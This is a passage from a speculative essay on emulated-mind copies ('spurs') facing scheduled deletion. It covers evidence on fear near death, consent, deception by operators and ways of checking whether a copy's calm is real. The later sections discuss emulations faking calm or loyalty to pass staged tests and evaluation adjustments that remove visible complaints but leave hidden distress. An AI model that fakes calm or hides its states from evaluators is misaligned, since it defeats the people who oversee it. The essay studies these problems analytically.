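Its flaw is that the spur survives each rehearsal. She thinks she is about to end, and then it's morning. After a hundred rehearsals, she remembers going on past six o'clock every time. By the rule above, her experience would suggest a 99 percent chance of going on again, while nearly all the spurs made from her really will end. Exposure cures a fear of spiders because the spiders really don't bite, but here it would calm her by making her wrongly expect a reprieve.

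People who come close to death have the same limitation, because everyone who can tell us about such an experience returned from it. Some of them fear death less afterwards, and *Which near-death experience features are associated with reduced fear of death?* (Pehlivanova, Carroll and Greyson, 2022) examines which parts of the experience go with the change. Buddhists also rehearse death on purpose. *Meditation-Induced Near-Death Experiences* describes meditations on the stages of a corpse's decay, and a Tibetan tradition of people called delogs, who are said to pass through death for hours or days and then return to teach others.

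Someone who holds the forgetting view could reply that the lesson isn't false, because morning still comes after six o'clock for the original, whom the spur ought to count as herself. On this view, the rehearsals would make her feel what argument alone couldn't. But the rehearsals don't match the view very well, because a saved spur wakes up remembering her afternoon, and nobody remembers a deleted spur's afternoon. To practise being forgotten, she would have to wake up without the memory, and then the practice couldn't train her because it would leave nothing behind in the template.

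The operator might try to remove the flaw by being honest about the odds. She could tell a thousand spurs that she will save one of them at random after six and delete the rest. The saved spur will have spent the afternoon believing, correctly, that she would almost certainly be deleted. That makes the first rehearsal fair, but it requires 999 deletions. After ten rehearsals, however, the surviving spur remembers winning ten lotteries in a row at odds of a thousand to one. She might reason that only winners are left to remember, so her record is no evidence about the next lottery. Or she might feel, as lucky gamblers do, that she will win again.

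Some employers would be content for emulations to feel safe when they aren't. Hanson expects emulations to agree that others may sometimes put them into simulations they can't tell from reality. He thinks an emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and be especially loyal. A spur who had been spared a hundred times might treat each six o'clock deletion deadline as another test. She would work well and make no trouble, but her employer would be relying on her false belief that she would survive.

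The rehearsals could still help, because the body's alarm can fade with repetition even when a person's opinions don't change. A spur who had sat through a hundred evenings might have a steadier heartbeat at six even if she knew that this time the deletion was real. But one terrifying evening could strengthen the alarm, as the shocks did in the mice, and it would affect every later spur. A careful operator would therefore discard the evenings that went badly, so the new template would know what being a spur is like only from the evenings that went well.

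## What do people feel when they know that death is near?

However a copy family prepares a spur for deletion at six o'clock, the preparation has to last until then. Nobody has observed a spur at that point, but many people have known that they would soon die, and some of them described how they felt. On the whole, they sound calmer than most of us would expect.

### Blogs and last words

*Dying is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson, 2018) describes two studies, published by Goranson and her colleagues in 2017, that compared people close to death with people who only imagined it. For the first, she looked for blogs by people with terminal cancer or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. She kept 25 whose authors had died while still writing them, and used the 597 posts from their last 12 weeks. Another 45 people, recruited online, each wrote one post as if they had terminal cancer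 and a few months to live.

The imagined posts contained more negative words than the real ones (2.25 percent against 1.70) and about as many positive ones, according to a computer count of emotional words. Readers who didn't know which posts were real also found the patients' posts less negative, and two of three panels found them more positive. As death approached, the patients used more positive words, while their use of negative words hardly changed. The difference in word counts is less certain than it looks, because the comparison treats the 597 posts as if each had a different author, though at most 25 people wrote them.

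The second study used prisoners' last statements, which Texas publishes. The state executed 500 people between December 1982 and June 2013, and 396 of them said more than "no". For comparison, 117 volunteers imagined that they would be executed the next day and wrote a last statement. Goranson also collected 188 poems by death-row prisoners, who were similar to the executed prisoners but further from death.

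| | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' last statements | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Death-row poems | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Imagined last statements | 7.0% | 6.4% |

The poems are an awkward comparison, since prisoners who write poetry may be gloomier than those who don't, and a poem may not be about dying. Averaged over both studies and all scoring methods, people near death were moderately more positive (by 0.31 standard deviations) and less negative (by 0.48) than people imagining it. When 151 people read 30 last statements, half of them real, they couldn't tell which ones the prisoners had written.

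### What does a positive word measure?

The program that counted the words scores "I am not happy" and "I am happy" as equally positive. It also counts "love" as positive, so a man who tells his mother that he loves her has used a positive word even if he is terrified. *A Focused Review of Language Use Preceding Death by Execution* (Hirschmüller and Egloff, 2018) describes an analysis of 79 Texas statements, 82 percent of which expressed love. People can express love and fear together. When a false alert in January 2018 told people in Hawaii that a missile was on its way, one resident posted "I love you all and I'm scared" (*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*). Suicide notes also tend to express more positive emotion than negative, alongside hopelessness and guilt, but this doesn't mean that the people who wrote them were content.

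*Positive Emotional Language in the Final Words Spoken Directly Before Execution*, an earlier study by Hirschmüller and Egloff, found more positive than negative emotion words in over 80 percent of Texas prisoners' final statements. This shows that most of these prisoners said kind or hopeful things, but it shows much less about whether they were afraid. Another analysis, of 283 statements, found words of self-comfort in 39 percent, which suggests that some of the speakers needed comforting.

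The prisoners also had an audience. Each man was strapped to a gurney and spoke into a microphone, with the warden and chaplain beside him and witnesses in separate rooms. From January 1996 Texas let the relatives of murder victims attend. The share of prisoners who made a last statement rose from 68 percent before the change to 82 percent after it, and the later statements contained more expressions of guilt and repentance. If the people listening can change what a prisoner says, his words are partly a message to them. About a fifth of prisoners said nothing, and we don't know whether they were calm, angry or too frightened to speak.

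The bloggers also had readers, many of them presumably friends and family hoping for good news. They wrote when they felt like it and were well enough, so someone who spent her last fortnight in distress might not have posted about it.

Interviews give some evidence that people near death aren't only putting on a brave face. Hirschmüller and Egloff cite a study of hospice patients who were sad about leaving life but mostly not anxious about death. In another study, old people with cancer seemed to accept that they would die but feared how it would happen, including pain and poor care. Patients may put on a brave face for interviewers too, but they could plausibly fear the process of dying more than death itself. A spur, or short-lived copy, has less reason to fear that process.

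### Prescriptions and changes of mind

People's actions are better evidence of their feelings than their words, so it helps to look at what they do when they can choose the moment of death and can also decline it. Oregon allows doctors to prescribe a lethal medication to adults with less than six months to live, who must take it themselves. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 637 people received a prescription in 2025. By late January 2026, the authority knew that 358 of them (56 percent) had taken it and died. Another 100 (16 percent) had died of other causes without taking it. The authority didn't yet know the outcome for the other 179. Its figures for the previous year were almost the same, with 96 of 607 people known to have died without using the prescription.

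The true share of people who never take the medication is probably higher than 16 percent, because some of those whose outcome is unknown won't have taken it either. Since the law passed in 1997, 5,520 people have received prescriptions and 3,691 have taken the medication. The remaining third either hadn't taken it or had an outcome the state never learned.

The summary doesn't include these people's reasons, so we can't conclude that they lost their nerve. Many were already very close to death. In 2025, 193 patients skipped the legal waiting period because doctors expected them to live fewer than 15 days after their first request, and some people that close to death will die or become too ill before they act. Others may have found their last weeks more bearable than they had feared.

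Some patients who didn't take the medication may only have wanted the option. Among those who did take it in 2025, 89 percent had been concerned about losing their autonomy and 89 percent about losing the activities that made life enjoyable, while 37 percent had been concerned about pain. If the patients who didn't take it had similar worries, having the prescription may have given them back enough control. Others may have been putting it off rather than refusing it. Of the 400 people who died by taking the medication in 2025, 42 had received the prescription in an earlier year, so at the end of 2024 they would have looked like people who had changed their minds.

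Some patients surely changed their minds, and some of those may have panicked, but we can't tell from the figures how many. The figures are also poor evidence that the majority were calm, since a person can be frightened and still do what she has decided to do.

Suicide differs from a terminally ill patient's choice to die, but in both cases people may reconsider. *The Experience of Dying* (Noyes, 1972) mentions in passing that people who had resolved on suicide reported a great sense of peace once they accepted death. Long-term follow-ups generally find that most people who survive a suicide attempt don't later die by suicide. For many of them, a crisis passed or treatment helped. This is good evidence that a wish to die is often temporary even when it seems settled, but the change can come days or months later, so it doesn't show that their resolve failed at the time. People who turn back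 at the last moment are also more likely to survive, so survivors' accounts probably make such reversals look more common than they are.

### Seconds from death

In 1892 the Swiss geologist Albert Heim published a description of his own fall from a cliff. Martinovic (2015), in *Experiencing death to improve life*, says that Heim fell about 20 metres after trying to catch his hat. In the account, which Noyes quotes, Heim saw scenes from his life as if on a stage, imagined his mother receiving the news, and felt himself drift into a blue sky "without anxiety, without grief". He gathered accounts from other survivors over 25 years and claimed that 95 percent of them had been in a similar state of calm.

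That figure is based on more than 20 people, mostly fellow members of the Swiss Alpine Club, so it may mean all but one or two. Climbers have chosen a dangerous sport, and those who remembered only horror from their falls may have given it up or preferred not to write to Heim. Heim also claimed that friends who had died in the mountains had felt the same peace in their last moments, which he could not have known.

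Noyes and the psychologist Roy Kletti translated Heim's article into English and looked for more cases among American climbers, skydivers and people who had nearly drowned. Noyes came to think that such experiences usually begin with fear and a struggle. His example is a nurse, first described in *On the Experience of Nearly Dying*, who had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. When her breathing became difficult, she felt frantic fear, which soon passed. She fought once more, then gave in and saw happy scenes from her childhood in vivid colour. She resented attempts to wake her.

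Noyes thought the calm comes when a person gives up hope, because the uncertainty ends. If he is right, renewed hope should bring the fear back. He illustrates this with a sailor in an Edgar Allan Poe story who grows curious about the whirlpool that is about to kill him, then starts to tremble when he sees a chance of escape. The sailor is fictional, so the idea still needs evidence, though it is plausible. Noyes also thought that panic might only be delayed, and might come out painfully once the danger was over.

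Later work makes Heim's 95 percent look much too high. *Depersonalization in Accident Victims and Psychiatric Patients* (1977), a study by Noyes and his colleagues, found brief detachment in nearly a third of people who had been in life-threatening danger, and concluded that anxiety was almost certainly one of the causes. So fear may produce the detachment, and a person who feels distant from her own fall isn't necessarily at peace with it. More than half of the earthquake survivors in *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* described a sense of unreality. One young woman knew that the earthquake was real but felt almost nothing, and kept expecting to wake up.

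The flood of memories doesn't always bring calm either. In *Memories of being injured and patients' care trajectory after physical trauma*, injured patients recalled panic and a fear of dying, though some had also seen their lives run past. One said it was like rewinding a tape as the car skidded off the road.

Everyone in these studies survived, so the studies probably understate how common panic is. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, disaster survivors often report seeing others who were too frightened to move, even when moving would have saved them. The foundation cites an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of people react this way. Those who died because they froze are missing from the studies. The bias runs the opposite way in studies of suicide attempts, where turning back keeps a person alive.

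Some of the survivors may also not have been close to death. Stevenson, Cook and McClean-Rice (1989), in *Are Persons Reporting "Near-Death Experiences" Really Near Death?*, obtained the medical records of 40 patients who had reported unusual experiences, such as seeing their own bodies from outside, while ill or injured. They judged that only 18 had been in serious danger of dying. This is a problem for using the reports to learn what a dying brain does, but it matters less for learning about attitudes toward death, because a person who wrongly believes she is about to die still reacts to that belief.

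### Half an hour's warning

For 38 minutes, the false missile alert in Hawaii gave many ordinary people reason to think they were about to die. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes an analysis of more than a million posts by thousands of people who probably lived there. Many were still anxious days after learning that no missile was coming. Jones (2018), in *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact*, calculated that expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes during the alert, as the missile supposedly got closer.

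Jones also found that the users who had sounded calmest beforehand reacted most. Their anxiety rose by 9.5 percent when the alert began and took 41 hours to settle, while the most anxious users became 10.5 percent less anxious. Part of this difference is probably chance, because people who happen to sound unusually calm or anxious at one time tend to sound closer to average later. The safer conclusion is that sounding calm on a normal day gave people little protection, so choosing calm people may not help much.

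Many of them weren't sure that the threat was real, and they could still take cover or ring their parents. If Noyes is right about hope, that uncertainty could have kept them afraid. Uncertainty might also have kept the passengers of Air Transat Flight 236 afraid when it ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided for about 30 minutes before landing in the Azores. The Globe and Mail's *Brain scans of passengers on near-disastrous Air Transat flight studied* reports that some of the 306 people on board developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Those cases show that the half-hour was terrible for some of them, but not how many sat through it quietly.

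Arranged by how much warning people had, the evidence has a gap in the middle.

| People | Warning | Hope of living | What they expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas prisoners | About 11 years on death row | Very little by the end | Mostly love, faith and regret |
| Bloggers | Usually months, often over a year | Little | More positive words towards the end |
| Hawaii residents | Up to 38 minutes | Many doubted the alert | Rising anxiety |
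| Heim's climbers | Seconds | None, as they remembered it | Mostly calm |

The people who were calm had either very long warning or almost none, while those with half an hour were frightened. People may need months to get used to dying, and a falling climber may be spared fear because he has nothing left to decide. Or perhaps all that matters is whether people have hope, not how much warning they get. The four groups differ too much to settle this, and none had roughly a working day's warning, as a spur would.

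### Predicting one's own fear

People are bad at predicting how calm they will be later. The economist George Loewenstein calls this a hot-cold empathy gap. A person in a "cold" state, meaning rested, fed and unworried, underestimates how much a "hot" state, such as hunger, pain, craving or fear, will change her.

*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which students could earn five dollars by dancing to the song "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Thirty-one percent of those who only imagined the offer said they would accept, but 8 percent of those who really faced it did. In another study, researchers asked people at a gym whether hunger or thirst would bother them more if they were lost in the woods without food or water. Sixty-one percent of those who had not yet exercised said thirst, compared with 92 percent of those who had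 just exercised and so were thirsty.

Van Boven and colleagues think the gap exists because emotion changes several things at once, and people can't observe the changes from inside. A frightened person's attention fixes on the threat, the threat seems nearer, ambiguous signs look worse, and she wants to get away. When she is calm, she can remember being frightened, but she finds it very hard to imagine thinking with her attention so narrowed.

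Owning something creates a similar gap. Students without a coffee mug would pay an average of $1.69 for one, while students given the same mug wanted $5.78 to part with it. The students without mugs guessed the owners would ask for $4.18. They knew ownership would raise the price but underestimated by how much. Someone who agrees at breakfast to give up her afternoon might similarly underestimate how much she will want to keep it.

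Familiarity can make the mistake worse. People who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny and thought first-time hearers would too, because they had lost track of what a first reaction is like. The lawyer who has been copied on 125 mornings, and has found herself the original every time, may misjudge how her spurs will react for the same reason.

This seems to contradict Goranson, whose volunteers imagined death as worse than dying people seemed to find it. She explains her result by two other errors of prediction. People who imagine a bad event forget what else will be going on in their lives, and they overlook their own ability to find something good in it. The prisoners wrote and spoke more about God and other people than the volunteers did, which fits her explanation.

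Both findings can be true if they apply to different stretches of time. Over months, people adapt to bad news better than they expect. In the few minutes when a threat becomes real, they are more shaken than they expect, and the defensive responses that take over as danger gets close would add to this. Goranson's patients and prisoners had already adapted by the time she measured them. But embarrassment, thirst and coffee mugs are very different from death, and no experiment can ethically test how people react when they are about to die, so it is unknown how far their real feelings would differ from what they expect.

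Even if some of the calm was a brave face, peace near death is common enough that nobody should assume a spur would panic. People also reverse decisions they made calmly, though the evidence doesn't show how often fear of death is the reason. A bigger problem with applying these records to spurs is that the calm people in them had so little left to lose. The Oregon patients who took their medication in 2025 had a median age of 76, and nine in ten were in hospice care. Heim's climbers were already falling. The prisoners come closest to a spur, since they were 39 on average and knew the hour and manner of their deaths, but they had about 11 years in a cell to prepare. The lawyer's spur is healthy and in the middle of her career, and she was expecting to go out to dinner until she saw the contract on her desk this morning.

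## Would a spur's calm fail just before deletion?

When the lawyer agreed at breakfast to make eight spurs, she didn't know whether she would be one of them. By six o'clock, the spur has known for hours that she is one, and she has lived through an afternoon that nobody else remembers. The deletion she accepted when it was hours away is now about to happen. These are reasons to change her mind, but it isn't obvious that they are strong enough.

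### A change of mind in numbers

People often plan one thing and do another when the time comes. Psychologists explain many of these reversals by discounting, which means giving an outcome less weight because it is delayed. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the psychologist James Mazur's hyperbolic formula, in which an outcome worth *V* after a delay *D* counts now as

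*V* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* is larger for people who discount more steeply.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 per hour for the lawyer's spur. She counts her deletion at six as a loss of 60. At eight the original will use her summary to help a client the spur cares about, and the spur counts this as a benefit of 100. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

| Time | Hours until deletion | The loss counts as | The benefit counts as |
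|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 8 | 12 | 16.7 |
| 2 p.m. | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 p.m. | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 p.m. | 0 | 60 | 50 |

She favours the arrangement at ten in the morning, is undecided at five and opposes it at six, though she has learned nothing new. In the morning the loss and the benefit are both far off, so the two hours between them hardly matter, but at six the loss is immediate and the benefit is still two hours away. If she discounted exponentially, taking the same percentage off for every hour of delay, the ratio between the discounted loss and benefit would stay the same all day, so she would either accept deletion at both ten and six or refuse it at both.

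The example needs very steep discounting. With these values, the change of mind comes 3 − 1/*k* hours before deletion, so it happens only if *k* is more than a third per hour. *Don't Let Me Do That!* mentions that researchers measure discounting with questions such as whether someone would prefer $30 today or $100 in a year. Someone who valued the two equally would have a *k* of about 0.00027 per hour, nearly two thousand times smaller than the spur's. At that rate she would still be in favour at six. Fear might make people discount far more steeply than they do with money, but nobody knows by how much.

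The result also depends on how much she thinks she is losing. If the loss were 50, she would favour deletion until the last moment, and if it were 80, she would turn against it at noon. Her loss may well grow during the day, because at ten she has no hours of her own and by six she has eight. That could change her mind even if she didn't discount the future.

Childbirth is a real example of people changing their minds as something unpleasant arrives. In *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice*, conducted at a Stanford hospital, many women who had little wish for an epidural when they arrived wanted one during labour. The women answered only after giving birth, so some may have misremembered what they first wanted, and the hospital may have encouraged epidurals. The comparison with deletion is also limited because labour is painful and deletion need not be.

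### Dread works the other way

Under the formula, a bad outcome bothers people less when it is further off. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, found the opposite in many people. They had 35 volunteers choose between different numbers of electric shocks to the hand at different times, up to about 15 minutes ahead. Overall, the volunteers wanted the shocks sooner, even if that meant having more of them. Eight chose the sooner shocks every time. Among the 25 whose choices the researchers analysed in detail, 12 preferred sooner shocks, four preferred later ones, and most of the rest chose fewer shocks.

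Story and colleagues attribute this to dread, which makes the wait itself unpleasant. In the model that best fits their results, dread gets stronger as the shock approaches, but the total dread still to come shrinks. If spurs are like this, a spur has most reason to object in the morning, with a whole day of dread ahead of her. She feels worst at one minute to six, but by then she has only a minute of dread left to avoid. She might even ask the operator to delete her at five to shorten the dread. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers could relax after the shocks, while a deleted spur gets no relief.

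Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, doubt that hyperbolic discounting explains everyday reversals. They point out that people's choices vary from one trial to the next and depend on how researchers describe the rewards. In their own model, which they have yet to test, people picture the future step by step from the present and ignore whatever lies beyond where they stop. A frightened spur who pictures events only as far as six o'clock would see her deletion but not the benefit at eight. The remedy would be to help her think further ahead, perhaps by talking about the original's dinner. This should work best if she looks forward to the dinner as her own, since otherwise it may only remind her that she won't be there.

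### Why she might stay calm

At one minute to six, the spur's office looks and feels as it did at five, and she knows only from the clock that her deletion is close. A symbol such as a clock can trigger defensive responses, but nothing in her body or surroundings reinforces them.

Her short life may help too, since many spurs would exist for only an hour. If the loss in the example grows in proportion to the time she has lived, a one-hour spur loses 7.5 instead of 60. She then favours deletion throughout, by 40 to 5 at the start and by 50 to 7.5 at the end. This doesn't help a spur who counts the loss of the decades that, before she was copied, she expected to live.

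She also remembers agreeing to this and why, and her reasons may still seem good. A prisoner facing execution or a dying patient did not choose to die and can blame a court or a disease. But the spur's memory alone is unlikely to keep her calm, because people can abandon a decision they remember making, like a dieter who orders dessert after deciding on salad.

The usual advice to people who expect to change their minds is to bind themselves in advance. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. The lawyer could similarly tell the operator at breakfast to delete each spur at six, whatever the spur says. This would ensure the deletion but wouldn't keep the spur calm, just as being tied up didn't stop Odysseus from begging his crew to untie him. Odysseus lived to be glad that they had refused, but a spur that begged at six would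 be deleted, and only the original could be glad afterwards.

The example also leaves out the largest change in the spur's position. At breakfast she expects to lose very little if she turns out to be the original. When she finds the contract on her desk, she learns that she is the spur and will bear the whole loss. If her calm fails, it may fail then, in the morning, with a full day's work still to do. A spur who is still calm at half past five, after knowing her position for eight hours, may already be past the hardest moment.

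### Pausing before deleting

An operator can pause a spur between two steps of the computation and delete her while she is paused, which no doctor can do for a dying patient. Nothing happens in the spur's mind during a pause, however long it lasts, so she can't feel the deletion. The last thing she experiences is whatever she was doing before the pause, such as reading the middle of a sentence. To her, this is no different from the start of a pause in which the operator moves her to another computer.

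The spur can panic only while she is running and believes the end is close. To prevent panic, the operator has to pause her before giving any sign of the deletion. This matters more the faster she runs. At a thousand times human speed, one second of warning by the operator's clock gives her nearly 17 minutes to be frightened.

Pausing a spur removes the last moment before deletion but not the hours before that. The operator can shorten the time the spur spends anticipating deletion only by changing what it knows.

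### Not telling her when

Japan gives prisoners on death row little notice of their execution. According to Asia Business Daily's *Death Penalty Notification on the Day Is Too Harsh*, until 1975 officials sometimes told prisoners the day before, so that they could see their families. Some prisoners then killed themselves and others caused disturbances, so the government began giving only an hour or two of notice. The government says this keeps prisoners mentally stable. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Japan Hangs Man in First Execution of 2026* (2026) reports that prisoners still learn of their execution only that morning.

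The short notice seems to have made prisoners fear execution every morning. Sakae Menda, who spent more than 30 years in prison before a court found him innocent, told The Independent that the terror began again each day after breakfast, when the execution squads would come. The guards would stop at his door, and he could breathe again only when they moved on. A criminologist quoted in Amnesty International's *Hanging by a Thread* (2009) said that the law promises prisoners peace of mind but "the policy is to break minds". In 2024, an Osaka court dismissed a lawsuit that two prisoners had brought over the practice, but Death Penalty News' *Japan court orders relook at lawsuit* (2025) reports that a higher court sent it back for another hearing.

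Solitary confinement was surely part of what made these prisoners suffer, and they waited for years, while a spur waits for a day. They also had footsteps to listen for, and a spur would hear nothing before she was paused. But a spur who knows she will be deleted sometime today could still be uneasy whenever she looked up from the contract, so hiding the time would protect her only if she didn't think about the deletion.

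The operator could go further and not tell her that she is a spur. She would find the contract on her desk, assume that she was the original doing extra work, and stop mid-afternoon, still expecting to have dinner. She would feel no fear of deletion. But the lawyer would have to agree to this at breakfast, and all nine of her would remember agreeing. Each would know that eight of the nine were spurs, so the original would spend the day worrying too. To prevent that, the operator would have to deceive the lawyer from the start, and then she wouldn't have consented to anything. The deception would also be hard to keep up if, as Hanson expects, emulations want reliable records of when they were copied. He also lists unexpected death among the things they needn't suffer.

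Even the milder version weakens her consent. A spur who knows she will end at six o'clock can change her mind at five to six, but one who doesn't know the time can't tell when she has her last chance to object. An operator could ask her again at four, when in the example she is still in favour by 33 to 30, and later pause her without warning. That is more honest than not asking, but choosing four o'clock because she will probably still say yes slightly rigs the question.

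### A random ending

Instead of hiding the time, the operator could leave it to chance. Suppose a computer deletes the spur with the same small probability in every minute, chosen so that spurs last eight hours on average. The chance that she is still running after *t* hours is then

*e*^(−*t*/8)

However long she has already lasted, she can expect another eight hours on average. Her position at five is the same as it was at ten, so the change of mind in the discounting example can't happen.

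The lawyer can agree to this at breakfast with full knowledge of the odds, so nobody has to lie. She mainly gives up control over how the spur spends her last minutes, including the chance to write a note to the original. The spur could also have a button to object at any time, though she might be deleted while making up her mind.

People already live with the chance of dying at any time and mostly ignore it, but their risk is much smaller than the spur's. A healthy 40-year-old has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying on any given day. The spur would have about a 1 in 480 chance of being deleted every minute. She might get used to this within an hour, or she might feel as Menda did about the guards' visits, but much more often.

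It would also be bad for business. About 12 percent of the spurs would end within the first hour, many of them partway through reading a contract, and 37 percent would still be running after eight hours. The operator could instead let each spur finish her work and then delete her with a probability of one in ten every minute, which would add ten minutes on average. But the risk of deletion would then begin when she sent her summary, so she would have a reason to check the contract again first. Any arrangement that deletes a spur for finishing her work gives her a reason not to finish, and a fixed deletion time avoids this problem.

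### Deletion during sleep

The operator could instead give the spur a virtual bed and delete her once she was deeply asleep. As with sedation, a spur who knew the plan might dread bedtime instead of six o'clock. Nobody can make her fall asleep naturally, and if she was frightened she might lie awake for hours, using the computing time her deletion was supposed to save. A spur copied from a well-rested lawyer to do an hour's work wouldn't be sleepy either.

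Sleep is better for consent than a hidden ending, because the operator can ask the spur at bedtime whether she still agrees. She can't change her mind once she is asleep, but she knows that when she lies down. If the operator tells her that she will wake up in the morning, she may sleep soundly, but the operator is relying on a lie.

If a family lied to its spurs, the lawyer would eventually find out how her spurs ended, and every spur copied from her after that would remember finding out. Those spurs would have reason to distrust anything the operator told them, including a truthful promise to let them live.

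### Retirement

The employer could avoid the problem by letting spurs live. Retiring them to a slow speed is as cheap as Hanson says only because a slow emulation experiences little. Cost is proportional to speed, so an hour of experience costs the same at any speed. A spur who retired at the start of Hanson's two-year era would experience less than 18 hours before the era ended if she ran at a thousandth of human speed, and about a minute if she ran at a millionth.

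Slowing her down saves money if computing gets cheaper, because she uses most of her hours later, when they cost less. She also doesn't have to face an end at six o'clock. But her future depends on the rest of the emulations' civilization, and Hanson thinks its instability would limit how long slow retirees could expect to last. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said he didn't know what would follow the emulation era, but that retirees would care greatly about it.

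It would also be an odd life. At a thousandth of the original's speed, the dinner she had been looking forward to would seem to last about seven seconds. Hanson compares retirees to ghosts, whom working emulations don't see unless they ask to. She could still have friends among retirees who ran at her speed, and most people would surely prefer that life to deletion. If the employer kept the promise, the spur could look forward to something of her own without needing to think of herself as the original.

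In David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, people make clay copies of themselves that last about a day. A copy that gets home in time can pass its memories to the original, so it has a reason to finish its errand and come back. Passing on memories this way would suit spurs well, because the original would remember their afternoon. But Hanson leaves the merging of minds out of his main scenario, since it would probably take a better understanding of the brain than the engineers in that scenario have.

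### Storage

Pausing the spur at six and keeping the file would be simpler. In Extropy, Hanson assumed that running a brain model might take 10^15 bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. The lawyer makes nearly three thousand spurs a year, so storing them all in full would take more than 350,000 terabytes. But each spur is almost the same as the template, so the operator would need to store only the differences. If one percent of the file changed in a day, a year's spurs would take under 4,000 terabytes. Hanson expects that an emulation could afford an archive copy every five minutes, which is 96 in an eight-hour day, so one more at the end shouldn't cost much.

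Being stored feels the same as being deleted, so the only difference for the spur is what she can expect beforehand. If the family has promised to restart her when computing is cheaper, she can think of six o'clock as the start of a long pause. If the family never restarts anyone, storage amounts to deletion. A vague promise might make her more anxious than no promise, if Noyes was right that hope sustains fear. A firm restart date, with money set aside for it, would be more convincing.

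Storage also lets the family change its plans more easily than retirement does. The family can delete a stored spur years later without frightening her, since she isn't running. But that would break the promise that kept her calm, and once the lawyer heard about it, the promise would no longer calm later spurs.

Some spurs might prefer deletion to storage, because a thief could copy the stored file. Hanson warned in Extropy that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation might torture millions of copies into working as slaves. The short story "Lena", by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about a man whose brain scan people have copied and put to work for decades. His copies are popular with users partly because they wake up calm, while most other scans wake up disoriented and soon panic. They are calm because he agreed to the scan before anyone knew what would happen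 to such copies. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about how emulations would feel, but it shows why a spur might ask for proof that the operator had deleted her.

Storage and retirement also don't suit police spurs and others whose secrets are supposed to be deleted with them. The operator could encrypt a spur's stored file and destroy the key, but then nobody could ever restart her, and she would know that before six.

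## How could anyone tell whether the calm was real?

Somebody has to check that the calm is real, whether a copy family screens for it, drugs its template or rehearses six o'clock a hundred times. The obvious way is to ask the spur, but what she says can differ from what she feels, and her answer matters to other people. If the lawyer's spurs admit that they dread deletion, her clients may take their contracts to a family whose spurs don't.

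### Choosing people who look calm

People applying for something tend to describe themselves as calmer than they otherwise would. *Testing personality in student selection* (Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer, 2025) compared the answers that 448 people gave to the same personality questions in a voluntary study and in the entrance exam for teacher training in Austria. Their average score for emotional stability rose from 3.48 out of 5 in the study to 3.97 in the exam, an increase of more than 0.9 standard deviations. No other trait rose by even half as much. More intelligent and more conscientious applicants raised their scores slightly more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that faking narrows the spread of people's scores and makes the scores worse at predicting behaviour.

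A spur gains nothing for herself by lying, since the operator will delete her anyway, but she might still lie to protect the original's income or out of pride. Selection can also produce false calm even if nobody sets out to deceive. Suppose an operator tries out 1,000 people. Ten would feel no fear of deletion, and 990 would be afraid, but 99 of those would hide it so well that nobody noticed. If the operator keeps everyone whose spurs look calm, she keeps the ten calm people and the 99 frightened ones, so about 91 percent of her templates produce frightened spurs. The numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever real calm is much rarer than the ability to hide fear.

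Some people may hide fear even from themselves. *The relationship between two types of impaired emotion processing* describes "repressors", who report little distress in stressful situations while their bodies show a lot of it. They may be up to a fifth of the general population. Exner, Kampa and colleagues (2023) note in *Repressive and vigilant coping styles in stress and relaxation* that most studies have found this mismatch, but they didn't. They had 96 students do arithmetic against the clock while explosions sounded and disturbing pictures appeared. The repressors reported less stress throughout, even before the test began, and their bodies reacted about as much as everyone else's. Exner and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may depend on being judged by other people, which hardly happened in their experiment. If the mismatch is real, an employer who chose templates by asking people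 how they felt would end up with repressors, whose spurs would sincerely say they were fine.

The employer may also prefer not to know. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They argue that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering but not the suffering itself. When its staff see a problem in how Emma thinks or behaves, software adjusts her until the problem disappears. If staff notice complaints more easily than fear, the adjustments will remove the complaints and may leave the fear. The lawyer has more reason to find out, because she may be the spur tomorrow.

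### Staged situations

Shulman suggests giving copies exhaustive psychological tests, putting them in staged situations, and observing their software directly. He wants to test their loyalty, which is easier to see in their actions than fear is. Still, copying would improve the tests. An operator can start two copies from the same saved state, tell one that her answers are anonymous, and tell the other that the family's biggest client will read them. Any difference between their answers shows how much the lawyer distorts her answers when she expects the client to read them. The Austrian study made a similar comparison, but its applicants had weeks or months to change between the two sets of answers. The test works only if the first copy believes the promise of anonymity, and she knows that the operator can record everything she does.

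The operator could also simulate an ending by telling a spur that she is about to be deleted, watching her, and then not deleting her. Hanson thinks emulations would learn to suspect such tests. A suspicious spur might act calm to pass, like the prisoner in Bradley and Saad's comparison, who behaves well without sharing the prison's aims. Or she might really be calm because she expects to survive. So calm in a simulated ending is only weak evidence that a spur doesn't fear deletion, though terror is strong evidence that she does.

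Deletion is routine for spurs, so a simulated deletion might not look suspicious. The operator could also record real deletions instead of staging them. But if she sometimes runs tests, every spur facing deletion has some reason to hope that it is only being tested. More elaborate scenes would be expensive. Hanson expects that intelligent background characters would usually cost too much to run in virtual reality, and a scene with a panicking colleague would need another emulation to play the colleague.

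### Watching the brain

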